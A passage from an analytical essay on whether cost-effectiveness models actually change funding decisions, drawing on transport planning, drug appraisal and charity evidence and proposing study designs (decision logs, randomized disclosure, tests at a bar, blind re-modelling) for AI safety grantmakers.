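The government's projects had an average return of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the whole list and 0.91 for the planners' choices. But most of the government's projects came from the previous plan, and some were ready to start quickly during a recession. Ministers may have been keeping old promises rather than ignoring the analysis.

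The planners also graded each project on criteria besides its return, including its effect on economic growth and its importance to the region. They then compared their list with one ranked only by return, and had to explain the differences to a steering committee of senior civil servants. One planner said the main aim was to avoid including too many projects with negative returns. Even so, more than 40% of such projects got in, counting those the government chose and those on a list of extras for a larger budget.

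The analysis also changed projects before anyone chose between them. The regions had proposed rail projects costing three to four times the expected budget, so the rail administration sent the regions back to look for cheaper solutions. A planner there thought the smaller versions had almost the same benefits at a considerably lower cost. A study that only compares accepted and rejected projects would miss this influence. But the evidence comes from interviews, and Eliasson and Lundberg had chaired the committee responsible for the analyses, so they had some reason to hope the work had mattered.

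Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2014) compared road decisions in Sweden and Norway. In Sweden, returns strongly affected civil servants' choices, especially for expensive projects, but affected politicians' choices only weakly, and only for small ones. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects officials selected. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support.

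Most of the Norwegian members of parliament Nyborg interviewed for *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis* found the analysis useful, but apparently not for ranking projects. They used the ratio of benefits to costs to spot proposals that needed political attention, though they seemed to rely much more on news of local conflicts. A grant committee could likewise question an investigator about a surprisingly low estimate and then decide on other grounds.

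### Pesticides and hazardous waste

Studies of American regulators have also given mixed results. *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) analysed decisions by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on whether to keep cancer-causing pesticides on the market. It covered pesticides that went through a special review between 1975 and 1989. It found that, contrary to some claims, the agency balanced risks to health and the environment against the benefits of each pesticide. Pressure from interest groups also influenced the agency's decisions.

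Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton found in 1999 that local politics and common biases in how people perceive risk influenced how strictly EPA officials cleaned up hazardous-waste sites.

The pesticide result shows that none of these statistical studies can establish whether officials actually used a calculation. An official who reads about a pesticide's dangers and its value to farmers, and forms an overall impression, might make the same decisions as one who follows a calculation. AI safety grantmakers who rely on judgment could likewise choose grants that match a cost-effectiveness ranking without having looked at one.

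### Whether the numbers came first

Decisions can also match the numbers because analysts knew what their superiors wanted, or because a committee settled on its figure and its decision together. Devlin and Parkin found signs of the latter in NICE's guidance on two drugs it recommended. For riluzole, a drug for motor neurone disease, the guidance gave a cost of £34,000 to £43,500 per QALY, but the main estimate in the technical appraisal behind it was £58,000, and none of the appraisals contained NICE's figures. For the obesity drug orlistat, the guidance described £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as good enough and implied that the drug met that standard, but the main independent estimate was £46,000.

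The committees may have had good reasons. They saw confidential evidence from manufacturers, and a later revision of the riluzole appraisal put the cost at only £16,500 to £20,000. But the record would look the same if a committee had wanted to approve a drug and then looked for an acceptable figure. The later, larger study has the same problem, because Dakin and colleagues left out any estimate that NICE said in its guidance it didn't believe. Some of the 82% accuracy could therefore come from committees rejecting figures that didn't fit their decisions.

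The Swedish data count against one version of this suspicion, that analysts adjusted their figures to please ministers. If they had, the government's favourite projects should have looked much better than average, and they didn't. It is harder to rule out that planners favoured their own preferred projects. In their review of Swedish practice, *Economic Analysis and Investment Priorities in Sweden's Transport Sector*, Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) report that having to do the analysis seems to make planners "trim" projects, cutting costs without losing much of the benefit. The effect is weaker for projects that are already profitable, as one would expect if planners were trying to get net benefits above zero.

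Trimming is valuable if the savings are real. But in a non-random sample of about 100 Swedish projects finished in 2014, final costs were on average 22% above the contract price. A project expected to cost 100 million kronor and produce 120 million in benefits has a return of 0.2. If it costs 122 million, its return is slightly below zero. Planners could therefore pass the test by designing a cheaper road or by underestimating its cost, for example through optimistic assumptions about the rock underneath.

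Planners could also get a project through cost-benefit analysis by choosing which options to compare. Andersson and colleagues describe a rail link from Malmö to the bridge to Denmark for which planners presented no ground-level option, leaving a very expensive tunnel as the only politically feasible choice. Even if every number in such an analysis were accurate, it would still support a decision that someone had made by leaving out the alternatives.

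An experiment can avoid most of these problems because chance determines who sees the evidence. Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported experiments in 2021 that covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, so the evidence did guide some decisions. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and researchers had tested their effect directly. No such tests support estimates of how much an AI safety grant reduces the risk of catastrophe.

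Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested how policymakers and others change their minds after seeing programme evaluation results. Their subjects responded more to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. If grant investigators do the same, they might back a project they had doubted after seeing a high estimate, but still back a project they liked after seeing an equally low one. The estimates would then influence decisions, but mostly by leading to more grants.

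### Whether AI safety funders meet the conditions

Several features were present where analysis seemed to matter most. There is a plausible explanation for why each would make a difference, but a handful of institutions are too few to establish which ones did, since NICE and a Norwegian road plan differ in many other ways.

Because NICE publishes its threshold, anyone can see that a committee approving a drug at £60,000 per QALY has gone well above the usual range. A net benefit of zero served as a similar threshold for the Swedish planners. AI safety funders have no equivalent. Coefficient's longtermist bar was a set of example grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund's threshold applied to scores rather than to estimates of value.

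Publishing a funding threshold in microdooms per million dollars might not help much. When a drug's cost roughly doubled, from £27,000 to £52,000 per QALY, its chance of rejection by NICE rose from 25% to 75%. NICE could respond so strongly because a twofold difference in cost per QALY often reflects a real difference between drugs. Estimates for AI safety grants are so much rougher that a sensible committee would respond far less to a twofold difference between them.

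NICE's committees have to identify reasons for approving an expensive treatment, and the Swedish planners had to explain their departures from the ranking. Decision-makers under such a rule can still overrule the numbers, but doing so takes more work than following them. Coefficient doesn't require its investigators to make an estimate, so they often have nothing to depart from. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closer to this arrangement. If Jaan Tallinn published a reason each time he changed an amount that its algorithm had produced, outsiders could see how far the process constrained him.

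**Timing of the analysis.** Swedish planners told Eliasson and Lundberg that an important criterion for the regions was how far a project's physical planning had advanced. Cost-benefit results often arrived too late, after politicians felt committed. The rail projects became cheaper because the administration asked for new versions while it could still change them.

AI safety funders mostly don't meet this condition, because an investigator usually favours a grant by the time she writes it up. But they could meet it more easily than a road administration, since their grantmakers often help design projects.

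Suppose the team asking for $2 million could drop one planned test and do the rest for $1.2 million, keeping 90% of the expected benefit. On the investigator's original figures, the benefit would be 4.5 microdooms instead of 5, or 3.75 per million dollars instead of 2.5. The cheaper plan is 1.5 times as cost-effective whatever the investigator guesses about how much the tests would lower the risk of catastrophe, because that guess multiplies both results equally. The extra $800,000 would buy only 0.5 microdooms, or about 0.6 per million dollars, which is below the imagined fund's bar of 1. The comparison with the bar does depend on the guess, but the investigator could still ask the team for the cheaper plan before anyone promised it $2 million.

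**Decisions by officials rather than politicians.** AI safety funders meet this condition best, since their staff don't need votes in particular regions. Donors can still make exceptions for projects they choose, as the Swedish government did when it reserved places for its own projects. Tallinn, for example, decided on a $1 million grant outside the S-process.

**A project's supporters don't control some of the inputs.** In 1993 the Swedish government set up a separate agency for traffic forecasts and planning models, partly so that the road and rail administrations couldn't choose figures that favoured their own projects. Several public authorities agree on the values that transport analysts are supposed to use. For the 2010 plan, these included 22.3 million kronor for a life saved and a discount rate of 4% a year. British analysts must add an allowance for optimism to their construction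 cost estimates.

An AI safety grant investigator usually chooses the inputs to her own estimates. Funders could instead agree on a shared handbook of figures, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe and how often companies adopt outside safety tests. This would make estimates easier to compare and harder to adjust for a favourite project. But an error in the catastrophe figure would affect every estimate that used the handbook. It would also go unnoticed, because funders can't check the figure against outcomes the way transport officials can compare a traffic forecast with the number of cars that later use the road.

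## How to test whether a model changed an allocation

Nobody can observe the grant a funder would have made without its model. In the imagined case, the fund can't make the decision again without the model, and the investigator may misremember what she thought before she saw the number.

A study needs a way to estimate what the investigator would have decided without the model. It could use her opinion from before she saw the model, or her decisions on similar proposals for which she never saw one. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a study, but two funders outside the field have come fairly close.

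### Decision logs

The simplest design is a log in which the investigator records a provisional decision and amount, reads the model, then records her final decision and amount. The funder counts how many decisions and dollars changed, and in which direction. In the imagined case, she might log "fund, $2 million", read a colleague's estimate of 0.5 microdooms per million dollars, and change her entry to "fund, $1.2 million" or "decline".

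If models guide grants, the investigator's decisions should move towards the model's result, mostly when that result and her first opinion fall on opposite sides of the bar. If she relies on judgment instead, she should rarely change her mind, even when the model's result is far from her opinion. Detecting rationalization requires two models of each proposal, one by her and one by a colleague who hasn't seen her log. If she fits her estimates to her conclusions, her model's result will nearly always match her provisional decision, while her colleague's will differ from it much more often. If critics like Green-Lowe are right that funders' criteria are unclear, two investigators who log the same proposal separately should often reach different decisions.

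A model can change a provisional decision only when its recommendation differs from that decision, so the funder has to count those cases separately. Suppose a fund logs 100 proposals, the model's recommendation matches the provisional decision on 80 of them, and staff switch to the model's recommendation on 10 of the other 20. Staff changed only 10% of all their decisions, but that was half of the decisions the model could have changed.

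Stanford Impact Labs, a research funder at Stanford University, tried something similar, which it describes in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. It receives over 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15. In its 2025–26 cycle, staff reviewed the letters as usual, and key decision-makers then saw reports from an AI system before settling the shortlist. The system ranked the proposals by comparing them in more than a thousand pairs. Stanford Impact Labs says the reports informed decisions on marginal proposals and raised points that the reviewers had missed. But it doesn't say how many decisions changed, and an AI system's ranking is not an estimate of value per dollar.

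GiveWell has come closest to measuring how much money a model moved. In 2023, its staff looked for faults in their own analysis of its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that addressing these problems led it to make about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and to avoid about $20 million that it would have. The $37 million was about 11% of the roughly $340 million total. In Chad, for example, GiveWell's usual source had greatly understated the harm from malaria, and correcting this led to more than $29 million in new funding.

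Another correction lowered the estimated cost-effectiveness of mosquito nets by 20% to 25% and changed no grants. Staff may have considered the new estimate and found that those grants still cleared the funding bar.

These figures are good evidence that models guide GiveWell's grants, but they come from its own staff, who worked out afterwards what they would have done. Staff had also predicted that the effect would be $5 million to $40 million in each direction, so they knew what result would justify the exercise. A log written before the corrections would have been more convincing.

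Keeping a log can also change behaviour. An investigator who knows that someone will count her changes might stick to her first answer to look consistent, or abandon it to look open-minded.

SFF could use a log to calculate exactly how much money an estimate moved. A recommender would save her values for each organisation before and after reading the estimate. SFF would then run its algorithm on both sets, holding everyone else's values fixed, and compare the resulting allocations. SFF's main round in 2026 recommended $63 million across 115 grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grant proposals. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, works much like the S-process and could fill a log quickly because it aims to hold a round every month. It expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

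### Randomized disclosure

People who look at a proposal twice sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to any model, and anyone relying on a simple log would attribute those changes to the model. A randomized trial avoids this. An analyst builds a model of every proposal, and the investigators see a random half of the models. They log a provisional and a final decision on every proposal, with the same delay between the two. Changed decisions on the proposals whose models they didn't see show how often they reconsider anyway.

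Suppose that investigators change 5% of their decisions without a model, and the funder wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. Researchers conventionally ask for 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of proposals needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85] ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 138

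or 276 in all. The requirement depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Decisions changed without a model | Decisions changed with a model | Proposals per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 864 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 | 276 |
| 5% | 25% | 47 | 94 |

Manifund counts 232 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, based on the public lists of two of Coefficient's funds. At that rate, reaching 276 grants would take about 14 months. The trial might finish sooner because it would also include proposals that Coefficient turned down, but Coefficient doesn't publish how many proposals it examines.

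It also matters when investigators log their first decision. By the time they write a full recommendation, they have usually made up their minds, and few proposals remain that a model could lead them to reject. They are more open when they write their first short note, but an analyst would then have less information to build a model from. Even that may be too late for projects that grantmakers suggest themselves, because a trial that starts with existing proposals would miss a model's influence on which projects were proposed.

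Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work, which creates another difficulty for the trial. An investigator who sees models for half of her proposals may apply what she learns to the other half. If a model persuades her that companies rarely adopt outside safety tests, she will remember this when she considers the next testing project, even if it comes without a model. Her decisions on the two groups will then be more alike, and the trial will understate the models' effect.

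The funder could avoid this by randomizing investigators instead of proposals, so that each person sees a model every time or never. But the trial would then need more proposals, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. With 12 proposals per investigator and a modest correlation of 0.05 between each investigator's decisions, the total rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55, to about 430 proposals. That would take 36 investigators, more than half of everyone in the field even on Hazell's higher figure.

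Funders that make small grants have many more proposals. The platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026, and 438 remained after it screened out the weakest. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, nearly all of them in 2026. Hardly anyone would expect a funder to build a model for grants that small. A trial is therefore easiest to run with these funders, but there it would provide the least evidence about Coefficient, whose grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

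Grants of such different sizes also make a model's effect hard to measure fairly. If a model changed only the $160 million grant, a count of decisions would show one change in 276. Counting dollars instead would make the result depend mostly on which group that grant was assigned to. The funder could divide proposals into size classes and randomize within each, but this doesn't help if the largest class contains only one proposal.

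The models themselves would take a lot of work. The six-researcher experiment described earlier took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, according to Sempere (2022) in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. At that rate, 276 proposals would take 720 to 1,350 hours, or 18 to 34 working weeks. The experiment used quick comparisons between grants, and Sempere recommends slower methods for important decisions. AI tools could greatly reduce the time and cost, since Stanford Impact Labs ranked its whole pool in two days for about $200.

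Some staff would object to withholding useful information from half of the decisions. The funder could show them the withheld models after they log their final answers but before it pays out any grants, and let them correct serious errors.

A clear difference between the groups would be the best available evidence that models guide decisions. If there were no difference, the trial couldn't show whether staff ignore models or normally write them to justify decisions they have already made. A trial of 276 proposals could also easily miss a rise from 5% to 10%.

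### Tests at a bar

If a funder has a numerical bar and records its estimates, researchers can look for two patterns without changing how anyone works. A sharp rise in approvals at the bar suggests that the estimates affect decisions, while an unusual number of estimates just above it suggests that investigators adjust them so that grants pass.

The rise is informative because a proposal estimated at 1.03 microdooms per million dollars is hardly better than one at 0.97. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, calls estimates at the time of a grant "pretty noisy" in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). The noise helps this test because it means luck largely determines which side of the bar a borderline proposal falls on. If the fund approves far more proposals at 1.03 than at 0.97, the difference in the estimates is probably the reason.

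Suppose a fund has a bar of 1 and receives 100 proposals that would honestly score between 0.8 and 1.2, spread evenly. The table gives the number approved out of the number recorded in each range:

| How the fund works | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.0–1.1 | 1.1–1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers ignore the estimates, and nobody adjusts them | 12 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Approvers follow the estimates, and nobody adjusts them | 3 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
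| Approvers follow the estimates, and investigators lift 15 favourites over the bar | 3 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 35 of 40 | 22 of 25 |
| Approvers ignore the estimates, and investigators lift every approved grant over the bar afterwards | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 37 of 49 | 13 of 25 |

Both patterns appear in the third row, as one would expect. An investigator has little reason to push an estimate over the bar unless her superiors will turn down proposals that fall below it. They then base their decision on the same number she used to justify her choice.

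Both patterns also appear in the fourth row, where the estimates had no influence. That fund makes the same 50 grants as the fund in the first row and fills in suitable numbers later. A jump in approvals is therefore good evidence of influence only if there is no pile-up. If there is a pile-up, researchers need to know when each person wrote down each number.

A pile-up of estimates just above the bar is fairly easy to detect. If estimates are spread smoothly, one close to the bar is about equally likely to fall on either side. Out of 40 such estimates, 27 or more would fall above the bar by chance only about 2% of the time.

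But a pile-up can have innocent causes. Estimates may land on the bar because people like round numbers and bars are often round. Investigators may abandon weak proposals before they record an estimate, which leaves a gap below the bar. They may also improve a project until it passes, as in the earlier example where the team dropped one test and asked for $1.2 million, in which case the project really is better.

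A change in the threshold helps to separate these explanations. The LTFF raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 and later to 2.9. If managers were nudging their scores, the pile-up should have moved each time, and a preference for round numbers wouldn't explain a pile-up at 2.9. A jump in approvals at the threshold wouldn't be evidence either way, because the LTFF's procedure produces one by design.

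Coefficient's global health programmes allow another check. According to Hickman, staff there start from default inputs and change them when they have a reason to. For example, they assume that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years and that an early-stage drug trial has a 50% chance of leading to the next stage. An auditor could count the changes and see whether those that raise the estimate are more common in grants that ended up just above the bar of around 2,000. Much of the data already exists, because staff record a best-guess return for every large grant. It is less clear how many rejected proposals have one, and without those estimates nobody can measure the jump in approvals.

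None of this works for Coefficient's AI safety grants, because the longtermist bar is a set of example grants rather than a number. A researcher couldn't solve this by choosing a number afterwards, because approvers would have had no reason to treat grants above it differently from grants below it, and investigators would have had no reason to aim for it.

### Blind re-modelling

A researcher can test directly for fitted estimates by having other analysts redo them from the same evidence, without knowing the funder's estimates or decisions. The sample should include both funded and rejected proposals. The researcher then divides each original estimate by the new one. If investigators inflate the value of projects they like, this ratio should be higher for the funded group.

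Honest estimates that guide decisions also produce this pattern, because the highest estimates tend to be too high. Suppose that every estimate, original or rebuilt, has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and that the true values of the proposals vary by about as much. If the funder supports the half with the higher original estimates, those estimates will be about 1.9 times the rebuilt ones for funded proposals and about 0.54 times for rejected ones. This is a 3.5-fold gap, even though nobody adjusted an estimate to justify a decision.

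If the estimates were honest and staff ignored them, there would be no gap, because the errors in the estimates would be unrelated to the decisions. A gap therefore shows that the estimates and decisions were connected, but not which came first.

Averaging the ratio over funded and rejected proposals together helps somewhat. An average well above 1 suggests shading, unless the outside analysts are simply more pessimistic than the funder's staff.

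The design works better with a decision log. The researcher can then sort proposals by the provisional decision the investigator recorded before anyone built a model. Honest errors should be unrelated to that first opinion. If the investigator's estimates exceed the rebuilt ones mainly for projects she already favoured, she either adjusted them to support her opinion or knew something the analysts didn't, such as how well the team's leader handles criticism. To reduce that difference in knowledge, the researcher could give the analysts the investigator's notes with the numbers removed, though the investigator may have written them to persuade.

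With estimates as rough as those in the example, detecting a twofold inflation would require about 80 proposals that the investigator favoured and 80 that she didn't. Rebuilding each of the 160 estimates once would take about 400 to 800 hours at the pace Sempere reports.

Sempere's own experiment wasn't a blind test, because the researchers knew that all the grants had received funding. The funder also hadn't published estimates to compare with theirs. Sempere gave the researchers a briefing that included some of his opinions, and he later thought it might have influenced their answers. After an hour's discussion, their estimates mostly agreed. He considers this a weak sign of accuracy, but group pressure could also explain it. Analysts in a blind test should therefore finish their models before discussing them.

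*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* took 18 public AI safety proposals that were still open on July 31, 2026, and forecast what would happen with no donation, a partial one, or the full amount. For Transluce, whose tools can be used to evaluate AI models, the outcome was whether a leading AI company or a government institute would document using those tools in an official evaluation. The forecasters couldn't yet know which proposals would get their money, so a researcher could later compare the forecasts with funders' choices. However, the exercise is small and left out projects, such as community spaces, that didn't suit this kind of outcome.

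### Event studies around reports

An event study compares decisions before and after an event with a known date, ideally with a comparison group that the event didn't affect. If timeline reports guide funding, a report that predicts AI sooner than the funder expected should soon lead to faster spending or more projects that produce results quickly. If funders use reports to justify plans they already had, spending should rise whatever the reports conclude. A report that argues for patience would therefore be an especially useful test.

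In practice there are too few events. Suppose Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving rises in seven years out of ten for reasons unrelated to its reports, such as richer donors. It would then rise after all three reports about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%) even if the reports had no effect.

Large grants also make yearly totals harder to interpret. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution equals 46% of everything it committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. A six-month legal delay would have made the totals for 2026 and 2027 very different without changing anyone's beliefs about AI. Comparing Coefficient with other funders doesn't help much, because they are far smaller, depend on different donors and read the same reports.

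Researchers would learn more from a revision to a funder's own model than from a timeline report, because they could predict more specifically which grants the revision should affect. Coefficient Giving recently changed how it compares its units of value with GiveWell's, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better. With a bar of 2,000, a recommendation with a return of 1,500 would rise to 2,160 and pass, while one at 1,000 would rise to 1,440 and still fail. If the model guides decisions, Coefficient Giving should start funding recommendations that used to fall between about 1,390 and 2,000, and treat the others as before.

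Even here, the new comparison coincided with a funding shortfall at GiveWell, which raised $307 million from other donors in 2024 against a median projection of $421 million. The shortfall left better grants unfunded. Coefficient Giving considers it less important than the new comparison, but an outsider who saw only the yearly totals couldn't separate their effects.

The designs differ most in what they ask of the funder:

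| Design | Cost | Strength of the evidence | What the funder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Low, apart from building the models | Moderate: some decisions would have changed anyway | Record provisional decisions from the start |
| Randomized disclosure | High: 276 models or more | Strong on whether models guide; can't separate ignoring from rationalizing | Withhold half of the models |
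| Test at a bar | Low if the records exist | Moderate: a jump without a pile-up is convincing, but both together are ambiguous | Have a numerical bar and share estimates, including those for rejected proposals |
| Blind re-modelling | High: about 160 rebuilt estimates | Strong on fitting if a log exists, weak otherwise | Share private files |
| Event study | Low | Weak | Nothing for a rough version; share the dates of decisions for a better one |

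### What the available data permit

Outsiders can already track AI safety funding in some detail. Manifund's database, Trace, which anyone can download, covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. But it includes rough guesses for funders that don't report their grants, and Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and some may be wrong. For one large donor pool, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace lists an estimated $47 million in giving, with only 9% of it attributed to particular grants.

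Coefficient's public lists are also incomplete. Manifund reports that they omit the recent grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute. Past totals can change too. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 figure for one of the two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. An event study therefore needs dated copies of the lists, because a later download may show different data for the same period.

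Funders publish the amounts they give more often than their reasons. Manifund publishes comments from its regrantors, who give away a budget on donors' behalf, next to the sums they gave. One regrantor wrote that they gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, because its main projects all seemed valuable for making AI go well. Comments like this have the same weakness as grant write-ups.

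The grantmaking.ai round is unusual because most of the applications are public, including rejected ones. A researcher could hide the funding decisions from analysts, have them model the 33 funded projects and 33 rejected ones, and check whether the funded projects look more cost-effective. If the estimates were as rough as in the earlier example, the two groups would have to differ about threefold for the study to detect it reliably. Like the studies of drug approvals and road projects, this study would show whether the reviewers' choices agreed with a cost-effectiveness model, but not whether the reviewers had used one.

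A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions privately and comparing them with their views after the public discussion. This is the same method as a decision log, except that it tests the effect of discussion instead of a model. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for that round.

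Everything else a test would need is in funders' private files: first opinions, estimates for rejected proposals, and the dates on which people changed their numbers. Some of this may have been recorded automatically, since online spreadsheets usually keep an editing history. A funder could use that history to see which inputs its staff changed after the first result appeared. If 45 of 60 such changes raised the result, and most of those were for grants that had started below the funding bar, the funder would have reason to worry. To protect applicants' privacy, it could let an outside auditor read the files and publish only the counts.

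First opinions are harder to recover because few people write them down unless asked. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF in August 2026, could ask for them from the beginning. By Manifund's count, the fund has one full-time employee and may give about $4 million this year, so its log would cover well under 1% of the field's money. Coefficient could collect far more informative data by adding two boxes to the short note its investigators already write, one for the decision and one for the amount they expect.
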